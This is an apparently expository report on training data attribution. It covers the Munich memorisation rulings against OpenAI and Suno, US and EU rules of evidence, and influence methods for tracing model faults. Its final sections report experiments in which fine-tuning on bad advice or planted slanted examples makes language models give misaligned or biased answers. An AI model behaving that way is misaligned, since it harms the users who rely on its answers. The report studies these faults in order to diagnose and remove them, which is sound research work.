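The OpenAI case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), GEMA showed that ChatGPT would return complete lyrics, such as those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", in response to very simple prompts. The court compared these outputs with the lyrics in the training data and, according to PwC's *LG München*, found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. The editors' headnotes to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), state the general rule that a court can establish memorisation by comparing a work with the output of a simple prompt. The court also held that a memorised text is a reproduction under German copyright law, because the parameters fix it in physical form and a user can make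 it perceptible.

The second case, LG München I (2026), concerned the music of six well-known songs, not their lyrics. GEMA objected to the copies Suno made for training in the United States, to the songs' presence in models stored on German servers, and to the outputs. GEMA won on almost everything. The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs and to disclose its revenue from them, and declared Suno liable for damages without setting an amount.

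Neither judgment was final in August 2026. The OpenAI case was under appeal and Suno could still appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union is also due to consider memorisation, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google.

### From training data to memorisation

The court used "memorisation" to mean that a model's parameters hold at least part of the content of a training item, not only patterns learned from it. The copy does not have to be exact.

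Suno did not dispute the first step in the proof, that it had trained on the six songs. It had downloaded them from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier.

The second step was to show that the prompts had not supplied the music. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a broad style such as "Latino Pop", but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno replied that the syllables and stresses of lyrics dictate the rhythm and the outline of the melody. The court accepted that a stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, but pointed out that a composer can set the same words to completely different tunes. This argument works because GEMA claimed only the music. If it had also claimed the lyrics, the prompts would have contained what it was trying to find.

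For the third step, the judges played the songs and the outputs in court and compared them using sheet music, most of it from an expert report filed by GEMA. They refused to appoint their own expert on whether the songs were recognisable, because the test is what an average listener hears and they considered themselves average listeners.

| Song | Identical prompts | Main similarity | Main difference |
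|---|---|---|---|
| Atemlos durch die Nacht | 176 | Same key and tempo, nearly identical chorus melody | No intro, one chord change missing |
| Big in Japan | 124 | Every note of the verse melody has a counterpart | Simpler synthesizer riffs |
| Daddy Cool | 14 | Verse asks and chorus answers, with similar melodies | Simpler bass, some chords changed |
| Forever Young | 12 | Verse melody differs by one note | Beat twice as fast, no trumpet solo |
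| Rasputin | 8 | Same rhythm in verse and chorus | Chorus in a different key, with a partly different melody |
| Mambo No. 5 (chorus) | 4 | Same repeated phrase over an alternating bass | Some notes a semitone lower |

Finally, the court ruled out other explanations. It considered the matches too long and complex to be coincidental, and noted that Suno had not claimed they were. It also refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert on memorisation, because Suno had offered no plausible alternative account of how the outputs arose.

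Suno also argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court called this irrelevant, since GEMA needed to show only that six songs were in the model. Suno's own description of training also hurt its case, because the court cited it in explaining how memorisation happens. Suno had said that the data can contain several versions of a work, which strengthens the learned link between details such as the lyrics and the accompanying music. It added that if a prompt includes those details, the musical features of the outputs will be mostly similar.

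### How strong the comparison was

The evidence is strongest for the songs whose pitches match over long stretches. Lyrics can influence where the stresses fall, but they can't explain why a verse of "Forever Young" differs from the original by only one note. The evidence for "Rasputin" looks weaker because the court relied partly on the identical rhythm to make up for differences in the chorus melody, and rhythm is the feature that lyrics influence most. The verse also echoes an old folk song, *Kâtibim*, which the model could have learned from other recordings. The court addressed this by treating the combination of a folk-like verse and a new major-key chorus as the creative element that the output had copied.

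GEMA's selection of outputs is another possible weakness. For each song, it submitted only the recording that showed the copying most clearly. It said other outputs also infringed, but did not submit them. It lost one claim as a result, for making the songs available to the public at times of the user's choosing, because a user might need up to 176 attempts to get a song. On memorisation, the court held that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the result. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* expects this finding to be a focus of any appeal.

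The court was right that repetition doesn't steer the model, but it does create more chances for a coincidental match. Suno produces two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts give 352 recordings. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of matching "Atemlos durch die Nacht" by coincidence, the chance of at least one match would be about one in 2,800. If a vague resemblance occurs by chance in 1% of recordings, the chance of finding at least one would be 97%. Selecting the best output therefore barely weakens the evidence from a long, detailed match, but it could make a loose similarity of style look like copying.

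GEMA could have tested the lyrics defence directly, without access to the model, by having a songwriter write new songs in the same styles and keep the music unpublished. It could then have entered the songs' lyrics, titles and styles into Suno and counted how often the output matched the unpublished melody. There should be many matches if lyrics largely determine the tune, and almost none if Suno was recalling songs from training. The research cited by the court doesn't settle this. It included *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), which found that nonsense words imitating the sound of a song's lyrics could make Suno produce music close to the original. That is consistent with both memorisation and Suno's claim that syllables shape the melody.

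### The English finding on Stable Diffusion

On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court of England and Wales found in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images in its weights (its parameters). The English and German courts were looking at different models and different evidence, so PPC Land overstates the conflict when it describes their decisions as "two readings of the same technical question". The Munich court said that not all models memorise their training data.

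The legal questions also differed. The English court had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the United Kingdom. The Munich court asked whether the parameters fixed a song in a form that technical means could make perceptible. Under its test, a song can be fixed in a model that contains no audio file, provided that the model can reproduce the song recognisably. A court that required a stored copy in a stricter sense might reject GEMA's claim even with the same outputs as evidence.

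The evidence alone is enough to explain the different results. Getty would also have had to prove under the Munich test that its photographs were memorised, and the English court found no memorisation in that model. The difference in law would matter more if a claimant proved in England that a model could reproduce a work recognisably. The Court of Appeal had listed Getty's appeal for 10 November 2026.

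### Where comparison stops working

A long, detailed match is usually enough proof when the developer admits using the work and the prompt does not contain the claimed material. An influence estimate would then add little and could give the defendant something new to dispute.

Failing to find a match proves much less. If a song appears in one out of every 176 outputs, someone who stops after 20 has an 11% chance of finding it. Suno has added a filter that it says blocks copyrighted lyrics, which could hide a memorised song without removing it from the model. The court noted that if a developer denies using a work at all, researchers can measure how confidently the model predicts it, since confidence is high for memorised material. This tests for memorisation but does not measure how much the work contributed.

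Comparison also can't always identify the source. This hardly mattered for GEMA, because every cover of "Forever Young" contains the same composition. But a record company that owned one recording would have to show that the model learned from that recording and not from a cover.

A work can also influence a model without appearing in its outputs. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case that the Munich court distinguished from Suno's, the plaintiffs' own expert said that Meta's model could not produce any significant percentage of their books. Training on the books could still have affected how the model writes, but proving such an effect would not necessarily help a claimant. The Munich court said that copyright does not protect the uncreative information in a work, and that German law permits the copying needed to analyse lawfully accessed works for patterns, unless the owner has reserved the right.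 A song could therefore have a high influence score because it helped a model learn disco, and that learning could be lawful. A royalty contract can provide payment for this kind of influence even though copyright law may not require it.

### What an influence estimate could add

An influence estimate could help determine whether an output came from the prompt or from training on the song. The expert would keep the prompt fixed and estimate how much less likely the disputed melody would be if Suno had trained without any version of the song. If the probability fell from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the prompt could not explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases. For "Rasputin", the expert could also compare the effect of removing all recordings of that song with that of removing all recordings of *Kâtibim*.

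Suno would have plenty to attack:

- **The specification.** Its generator combines a transformer, which predicts the next piece of audio, with a diffusion model, which removes noise in steps. The expert would have to choose which part to score, and different choices could give different answers.
- **Other versions.** If the expert removed one recording and left the covers in, the estimate could be close to zero even for a memorised song.
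- **Validation.** The expert would need to show that the method predicts the effect of removing one particular song from a model of this kind. The modest correlations that Deng and colleagues found for music models were for random removals.
- **Selection.** An estimate for the most incriminating of 352 recordings says little about the other 351.

GEMA would have equal reason to distrust an estimate offered by Suno. The low-loss penalty could give a thoroughly memorised song a low score, which Suno could present as evidence that it had barely used the song.

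#### Damages

The size of a contribution could matter more for damages. The court noted that the harm is hard to calculate because GEMA doesn't know how many other outputs resembled the songs. For the US training copies, GEMA can claim either its actual loss and Suno's profits, or a lump sum within limits set by statute. The lump sum does not depend on a precise measure of the songs' contribution.

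If GEMA claims a share of Suno's profits, an accurate influence estimate might help Suno. The damages order covers four of the six songs, and the training data held millions of recordings. Suno would probably have earned almost the same revenue from a model trained without those four songs. Even if $100 million were divided equally among two million recordings, the four songs' share would total $200. GEMA could object that such estimates measure the songs' value to the model as a whole, when its complaint is that Suno's users could obtain recognisable versions of famous songs without a licence.

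Counting those versions would be more useful for that complaint. The court ordered Suno to disclose the number and extent of its infringing acts. If Suno has kept the outputs, an expert could search them for the four melodies, check a sample by ear and estimate how many users received a recognisable copy. Suno could dispute the search's error rate, but the parties could check it by listening to more recordings, without retraining the model.

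## Rules of evidence and proof in the United States and the European Union

GEMA won in Munich without an influence estimate. A claimant who wants to use one in an American federal court, where copyright suits go, must first persuade the judge to admit it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the test. A qualified expert may give an opinion if the side offering it, called the proponent, shows the judge that four things are more likely than not:

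1. The expert's knowledge will help whoever decides the facts.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 added the words "more likely than not". It followed more than 500 comments, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules, explains that many courts had been treating the conditions as questions of weight, which are for the jury, rather than deciding first whether they were met. In practice, juries were hearing experts whose methods no judge had found reliable.

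In US courts, "more likely than not" is both the test for admitting expert evidence and the usual standard of proof in a civil case, so the two can be confused. A judge might think it 60% likely that an attribution method is reliable and admit an estimate produced with it. If the estimate implies a 30% chance that a song caused an output, the claimant still loses unless other evidence raises that chance above 50%.

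### An influence estimate under Daubert

Judges usually assess reliability with five factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993): testing, peer review, the known or potential error rate, standards controlling the method's use, and general acceptance among scientists. The Court held that general acceptance is not a precondition, so judges can admit a new method based on the other factors.

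Testing is the proponent's strongest argument, because an influence estimate predicts the result of an experiment that someone can run. An expert using MAGIC could cite its near-perfect agreement with retrained models. The opponent would reply that those tests removed random examples, and that the method did badly on a full pretraining run. If the disputed song was in the pretraining data, the good scores are for a different task.

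Peer review supports the use of these methods in court less than it seems to. TRAK and several other methods have appeared at the field's main conferences, but reviewers there judge whether a paper advances research, not whether its method could decide a lawsuit. The same literature includes the papers describing influence functions as fragile. A commercial attribution company that keeps its method secret can't offer even this limited support from peer review.

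Most proponents would struggle to establish an error rate, because a linear datamodeling score (LDS) is not one. Tests on planted or filtered text come closer to what a judge has in mind, but the influence methods did much better on some grammatical patterns than on facts, and the opponent would ask which result applies to a song.

An expert could also measure false alarms directly by scoring works whose removal is known to change nothing. If 300 such works produced no false alarm, the expert could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. A high score would then be good evidence about a song the claimant had suspected from the start, but poor evidence about one found by a search, since a 1% rate applied to a million works gives 10,000 false alarms.

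There are no agreed standards for estimating training-data influence, and changing the damping or projection size can reorder the results. The proponent's best answer is a specification written before anyone computed a score, and open-source code that the other side can run. Without these, the opponent can suggest that the expert picked the most favourable of many rankings.

Whether influence estimates are generally accepted depends on their use. Researchers accept them for debugging, but an opponent could cite the cautions that Grosse, Liu and their colleagues attach to their own methods. General acceptance matters more in some state courts, where a dispute over a royalty contract may well end up. Courts in New York and California, where much of the American music business is based, still ask whether scientists generally accept a new technique.

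On present evidence, a federal judge could reasonably admit a MAGIC estimate of how a fine-tuning dataset affected one output, but exclude an EK-FAC ranking offered to prove that a particular song in the pretraining data caused the output.

### Rule 707 and scores without an expert

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, but it does not clearly cover a collecting society's accountant who brings a printout showing that a song contributed 12% of a generated track and doesn't know how the attribution company reached that number. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who finds the existing rules adequate for experts but sees a gap in cases like this. Bellin would fill it by treating an AI system's statements as hearsay, like the statements of a person who isn't in court.

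The advisory committee tried another solution, Rule 707. In May 2025 it recommended publishing a version that covered machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions if the same conclusion from a witness would fall under that rule. Simple scientific instruments such as thermometers were exempt. According to Proskauer, the vote was 8–1, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

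The committee received more than 70 written comments, which disagreed about whether the rule was needed. The Justice Department argued that it "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. The American Bar Association also called it redundant. One witness had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, according to testimony in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

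Other critics objected to the drafting. The American Association for Justice feared that the term "machine-generated" would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Some commenters expected the cost of technical experts to favour rich litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. For example, parties might read the rule as permission not to call an expert.

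On 7 May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft. It replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", required notice to the other side, and required the proponent to use an expert after all, allowing other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The committee decided to have technology experts review this version before sending it out for comment. Proskauer attributes that decision to the Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees and met on 3–4 June. But the official record of that meeting, the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee* (2026), lists Rule 707 only as a matter under continued consideration, so the decision was the one taken in May.

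The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. A group of litigators asked the committee, in LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. The prospects for the AI rulemaking project look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

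The draft is still useful for its explanatory note, which lists what a court should look at:

- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it;
- whether the opponent knows enough about how and why it works.

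A judge can already ask the same questions under Rule 702. The accountant's printout would do badly on them, because neither STIM's licence terms nor SOCAN's announcement describes any check against retraining. Under the note, a court should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, but a proponent can overcome this problem with validation studies that show a low error rate. An influence function is easy to explain because it is a published formula, but the validation studies are missing.

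### Valid in general, valid as applied

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists advising the White House, reviewed the forensic methods that match a trace to a source. Its report distinguished two kinds of validity that courts had been conflating. *Foundational validity* means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with known error rates. *Validity as applied* means that the examiner used the method properly in the case at hand. PCAST linked these to the third and fourth conditions of Rule 702, respectively.

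Capra (2024), the advisory committee's reporter, recalls that Eric Lander, co-chair of the PCAST project, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 so that it could attach a long note on forensic reliability. The committee couldn't, because notes may only explain real amendments. But the PCAST report convinced Capra that something had to be done, and the note to the 2023 amendment warns forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty for subjective methods.

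PCAST accepted that comparing a crime-scene fingerprint with a suspect's is foundationally valid, mainly because of two studies in which examiners judged prints whose true source the researchers knew. In an FBI study, examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or one in 604. In a Miami-Dade police study, the rate was one in 24. Allowing for sampling error, PCAST calculated that the rates could be as high as one in 306 and one in 18, far higher than most jurors would expect.

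Those figures don't establish that a particular match is sound. PCAST also asked whether the examiner had passed proficiency tests, whether the crime-scene print was as clear as those in the studies, and whether the examiner had marked its features before looking at the suspect's print. An examiner who looks at the suspect's print first may start to see its features in the crime-scene print.

Training data attribution has the same weak point, since an expert who has already seen the disputed song's score can find reasons to prefer the settings that produced that score. A method that is sound in general can also fail in a particular application. For example, an expert who ran MAGIC on a rough reconstruction of the original training run would be using a well-tested method on the wrong model. Fingerprint examiners have been tested on thousands of comparisons with known answers, but nobody has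 yet published an equivalent test of influence methods on songs in a commercial music generator.

### General and specific causation

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts distinguish general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease at all, from specific causation, whether it caused this claimant's disease. *Daubert* concerned two children with birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The families had to show that Bendectin could cause such defects and that it had caused their children's.

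General causation is usually easy to prove for training data. No developer would deny that lyrics in the data can make a model reproduce lyrics, and the filtering experiments showed that training data can also affect a model's grammar and factual knowledge. The dispute is over whether a particular song led to a particular output from a particular model.

When the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back, the appeals court decided in 1995 that the families needed evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk. The reasoning is simple arithmetic. If 10 in 10,000 children have a defect without the drug and 20 in 10,000 have it with the drug, then 10 of the 20 exposed cases are extra. Picking one of the 20 at random gives a 50% chance of picking an extra case. With a relative risk RR, which is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it, the formula is

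$$P(\text{caused by the exposure})=\frac{RR-1}{RR}$$

An influence estimate can supply the relative risk. The loss on an output is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so a predicted change in total loss converts into a ratio of probabilities.

| Relative risk | Probability of causation | Rise in log-probability due to the song |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.69 |
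| 3 | 67% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.30 |

This works only if the size of the estimate is accurate. If a song raised the log-probability by 0.75, the relative risk would be 2.1 and the probability 53%. A first-order estimate that was a third too low would give 0.5, a relative risk of 1.65 and a probability of 39%, and the claimant would lose. TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude in MAGIC's tests, so an expert shouldn't put their raw output into this formula.

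### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

The doubling rule is disputed even in medicine, and some courts let claimants with a lower relative risk rely on other evidence. The rule depends on several assumptions, some of which fit training data better than others.

Comparing exposed and unexposed groups assumes that they are otherwise alike. This is a constant concern for epidemiologists, because people who take a drug often differ in other ways from people who don't. Retraining a model avoids the problem because it is an experiment in which the developer changes the training data and keeps everything else the same.

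The rule also assumes that the average risk applies to the individual model, which can be wrong when a song's effect depends on the random seed used in training. Suppose that without the song, every seed gives a model that plays the disputed melody in 1% of its outputs. With the song, nine seeds in ten still give 1%, and the tenth gives 11%. The average rises from 1% to 2%, so the rule gives a 50% probability that the song caused any given appearance of the melody. The correct probability is 0% for nine of the models and 91% for the tenth. Although a doctor can't rerun a patient's life to find out which kind of patient this is, a court can order someone to run the deployed model a few thousand times and count how often the melody appears. The court should get that count before it considers evidence about averages.

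The formula also assumes that each case either would not have occurred without the exposure or would have occurred in the same way anyway. Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected to this assumption in epidemiology since the 1980s. An exposure that hastens a disease can contribute to cases that the formula treats as background, so the true probability of causation may be well above the calculated one.

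The same problem arises with generative models. A model trained on a song might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and play the melody whenever the number is below 0.02. If the model trained without the song plays it for numbers below 0.01, half of the first model's outputs of the melody would have appeared anyway. If it instead plays the melody for numbers between 0.50 and 0.51, none of them would have. The relative risk is 2 in both cases, but the probability of causation is 50% in the first and 100% in the second. The difference comes from how a programmer ordered the options, which is a poor basis for a verdict. For a single pair of models, the formula therefore gives a minimum for the probability of causation.

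The rule fails when a song is duplicated in the training data, because removing either copy alone may leave the relative risk at 1. Courts have faced this problem when two fires merged and destroyed a house that either would have burned down alone, and they usually hold both fire-setters responsible.

Finally, a birth defect is a fixed outcome, but the parties to an AI case can argue over what "the output" is. If the output is a melody that matches the song note for note, the probability of producing it without the song may be close to zero and the relative risk very high. If the output is a cheerful disco tune in a minor key, the model might produce one 30% of the time with the song and 29% without it, so the probability of causation is about 3%. The claimant will want the narrow description and the developer the broad one. A court has to choose between them under the law of copying before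 it can use the statistics.

### The Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 helps people injured by defective products by making the defendant disclose evidence and, in some situations, shifting the burden of proof, rather than by screening experts. It is due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside any commercial activity.

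The Directive compensates individuals for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it can't be used to claim royalties. A more suitable claimant would be someone who took a dangerous dose of a medicine on a health app's advice and suspects that the developer trained the app on forum posts with the wrong doses.

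The claimant must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. This includes documents that the developer would have to compile from existing material. It is less clear whether a court could order the developer to compute influence scores, because that is closer to running a new experiment.

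Access of this kind seems to matter a great deal. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the difference, since challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain it. The coding adds to this problem because it counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is also a mark of a strong case. One person did all the coding.

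Normally the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive makes the court presume some of this:

- It presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
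- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The preamble mentions machine learning as an example of such complexity. The developer can rebut every one of these presumptions. If the claimant has won a presumption that unscreened forum posts led to the bad advice, the developer could remove the posts, repeat the fine-tuning, and show that the app recommends the dangerous dose just as often. The developer could also use an influence estimate to try to show this with less computation.

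The rebuttal may be less useful than the developer hopes. The Directive requires a causal link between the defect and the injury, and an app that recommends overdoses is probably defective whatever caused it to do so. If the forum posts were not the cause, the fault still lies elsewhere in the developer's product. The estimate is more useful when the alleged defect is the failure to screen the data, because the developer can then argue that screening would have made no difference.

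A claimant who relies on a high score needs a method with few false alarms, while a developer who relies on a low score needs one that rarely misses a real cause. Current methods often miss real causes, especially when many documents state the same fact, as Yu and colleagues found. Fifty forum posts repeating the same wrong dose could therefore all get low scores. A court should give a low score little weight unless the developer has planted similar posts in a comparable model's training data and shown that the method finds them.

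A developer that kept no training data or checkpoints has little to disclose and might escape the presumption for withholding evidence, but it would then have nothing to rebut the other presumptions with. National law determines how convincing the rebuttal must be, since the Directive doesn't set a common standard of proof. German courts normally require the judge to be firmly convinced, which is a higher standard than a probability just over 50%.

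### One threshold or several

A single threshold is useful because everyone knows it in advance. Deciding for the side that is more likely to be right also produces the fewest wrong verdicts overall, if the probabilities are accurate. A single threshold also treats claimants alike. If the required proof rose with the amount at stake, the people with the largest losses would face the hardest test, and a developer could make the test harder by exaggerating how much a judgment would harm its business.

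The argument for several thresholds starts from the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. If wrongly acting costs W and wrongly failing to act costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

$$\frac{W}{W+M}$$

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If publicly naming the wrong supplier as the source of poisoned data does four times as much harm as failing to name the real source, the threshold is 80%. If setting aside a safe file for inspection does one-nineteenth as much harm as missing a dangerous one, the threshold is 5%. American law already varies the standard in this way, from more likely than not in most civil cases, through "clear and convincing evidence" for some allegations such as fraud, to proof beyond reasonable doubt for crimes. But it sets the standard by type of case, and judges don't recalculate the harm of each mistake for every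 defendant, which addresses most of the worry about manipulation.

A single threshold works worst for large groups of similar claims. Suppose 1,000 songwriters each have a 40% chance of having contributed to some harm or profit. With a threshold of 50%, none of them would be paid, although about 400 should be. If better evidence raised the figure to 60%, all of them would be paid in full, including about 400 who shouldn't be. In the 40% case, paying each songwriter 40% of the claim would make the total about right, but each would receive too much or too little. Courts rarely do this, but there are precedents. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to market share, because the women couldn't identify who had made the pills.

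All of these thresholds apply to the probability that a claim is true. Replacing them with a fixed LDS threshold in a statute or contract would be a mistake, because seed noise lowers the LDS much more on some tasks than on others. A minimum of 0.5 could reject a perfect method on a noisy image task and accept a mediocre one on a less noisy text task.

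## Tracing a model's fault to its training data

Engineers looking for the cause of a model's fault can treat influence estimates as leads to test, because they don't have to convince a court. Cheng and colleagues wrote that attribution could help developers find the data behind bias, misinformation and toxicity. In later experiments, the estimates often identified data that affects a fault, but removing that data often left much of the fault in place.

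A full investigation has five steps:

1. Define the fault as something measurable, such as the share of answers to a fixed set of questions that a judge rates as harmful.
2. Rank the training data by estimated influence on that measure.
3. Remove or change the highest-ranked data.
4. Retrain the model from the same starting point, preferably with several seeds.
5. Compare the result with a control, usually a model retrained after removing the same amount of data at random.

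The influence estimate is used only at step 2, to list training data that may have caused the fault. Changing the data and retraining the model then tests whether it did. The control is necessary because removing even randomly chosen data can weaken a fault. In one test by Rosser and Lee, removing a random half of the training data cut a model's rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%.

### Planted opinions

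Panda and colleagues tested f-INE, which scores a training item by how detectable its removal would be, on a fault they had planted. To LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions and answers, they added 50 examples with negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture. The resulting model gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion than a model fine-tuned on the clean data. Each figure comes from only ten two-choice questions.

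The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS. LESS missed, for example, a story about Biden's childhood that only hints at criticism. LESS uses only the average gradient match over training, which was unremarkable for this story. f-INE compares the whole spread of matches, and a few very high ones put the story in its top 10%.

The top fifth of this dataset is about 220 examples, so only about one in seven was slanted about Biden. Removing all 220 would still leave up to 20 slanted examples in the data. Panda and colleagues measured how many of the slanted examples the ranking found, but not whether removing the flagged data eliminated the model's slant. The comparison with the clean model shows that the planted examples together caused the slant, but not which ones contributed.

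### One guilty source among a thousand

When few sources cause a fault, even a good attribution method flags mostly sources that didn't cause it. Suppose one of a model's 1,000 training sources caused a fault, and the method flags 91% of sources that cause a fault and 5% of those that don't. On average, it flags 0.91 sources that caused the fault and 0.05 × 999 ≈ 50 that didn't, or about 51 in total. The chance that any particular flagged source caused the fault is 0.91/50.86, or 1.8%.

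For a search, this is a good result. The engineer has 51 sources to examine instead of 1,000, with a 91% chance that the source at fault is among them. They can remove all 51 and retrain. If the fault disappears, they can put half of the sources back, retrain, and keep halving the list. This would isolate a single source in about six more rounds, and leaving the others out of a few experiments would do them no harm.

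The same list would be indefensible as an accusation. Publicly blaming all 51 suppliers would wrong at least 50 of them, and blaming one at random would be a mistake 98% of the time. A flag alone would make a supplier's guilt more likely than not only if the false-positive rate were below about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

Further tests can narrow the list if their errors are independent. A source that failed two independent tests with these error rates would have a 25% chance of having caused the fault, and one that failed three would have an 86% chance. Three runs of the same method on the same model would not be independent, because they would repeat most of the same mistakes.

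### Faults with many sufficient causes

The halving search works when one source caused the fault, but fails when many sources could each have caused it alone. This happens with emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. A model trained on bad career advice, for example, may start giving dangerous answers about medical emergencies.

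Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They asked it 44 questions ten times each, and another model judged the answers. To rank the training examples, they used EK-FAC to estimate each one's influence on the misaligned answers relative to the aligned ones. They then tried various ways of removing a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each, varying the starting weights and the data order.

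| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to the classifier | about 47% |

Removing examples from the top of the ranking and removing them from the bottom gave results almost 15 points apart, so the ranking clearly carried information. But removing the most influential fifth did not come close to fixing the fault. In another of their experiments, training on a random 5% of the bad advice made the model at least as misaligned as training on all of it, so the remaining 80% was far more than enough to cause the fault.

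The most influential examples were not simply the most harmful ones. When half of the advice was good, the safety classifier separated good from bad almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EK-FAC scored only 0.917, yet filtering by its scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by the classifier's. This advantage over a classifier may not be general, however. In a similar 2025 test on bad medical advice by Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues, removing the top-ranked examples helped about as much as removing those flagged by a safety classifier, as Epifano (2026) reports in *Correct, Don't Delete*.

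The rankings also depended on the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. An outside investigator without access to the faulty model who uses an open one instead could therefore suspect very different training data.

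Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, so they knew which examples caused the fault. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

| Method | Risky advice removed | Ordinary chats removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
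| Similarity of internal activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.0% |

The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the judge is a language model that reads each training example. Both worked much better than EK-FAC. EK-FAC's advantage over random removal could be sampling noise, since each rate comes from 800 answers. EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than activation similarity did but left twice as much misalignment. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which studied toxic language, also found standard influence functions ineffective at identifying harmful training records and developed an adapted version.

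If harmful data is easy to recognise, an investigator should start by having a model read the training data. Influence estimates are more useful when the harmful data looks harmless, or when the investigator needs to know which of many harmful examples did the most damage.

### Scoring a concept instead of one answer

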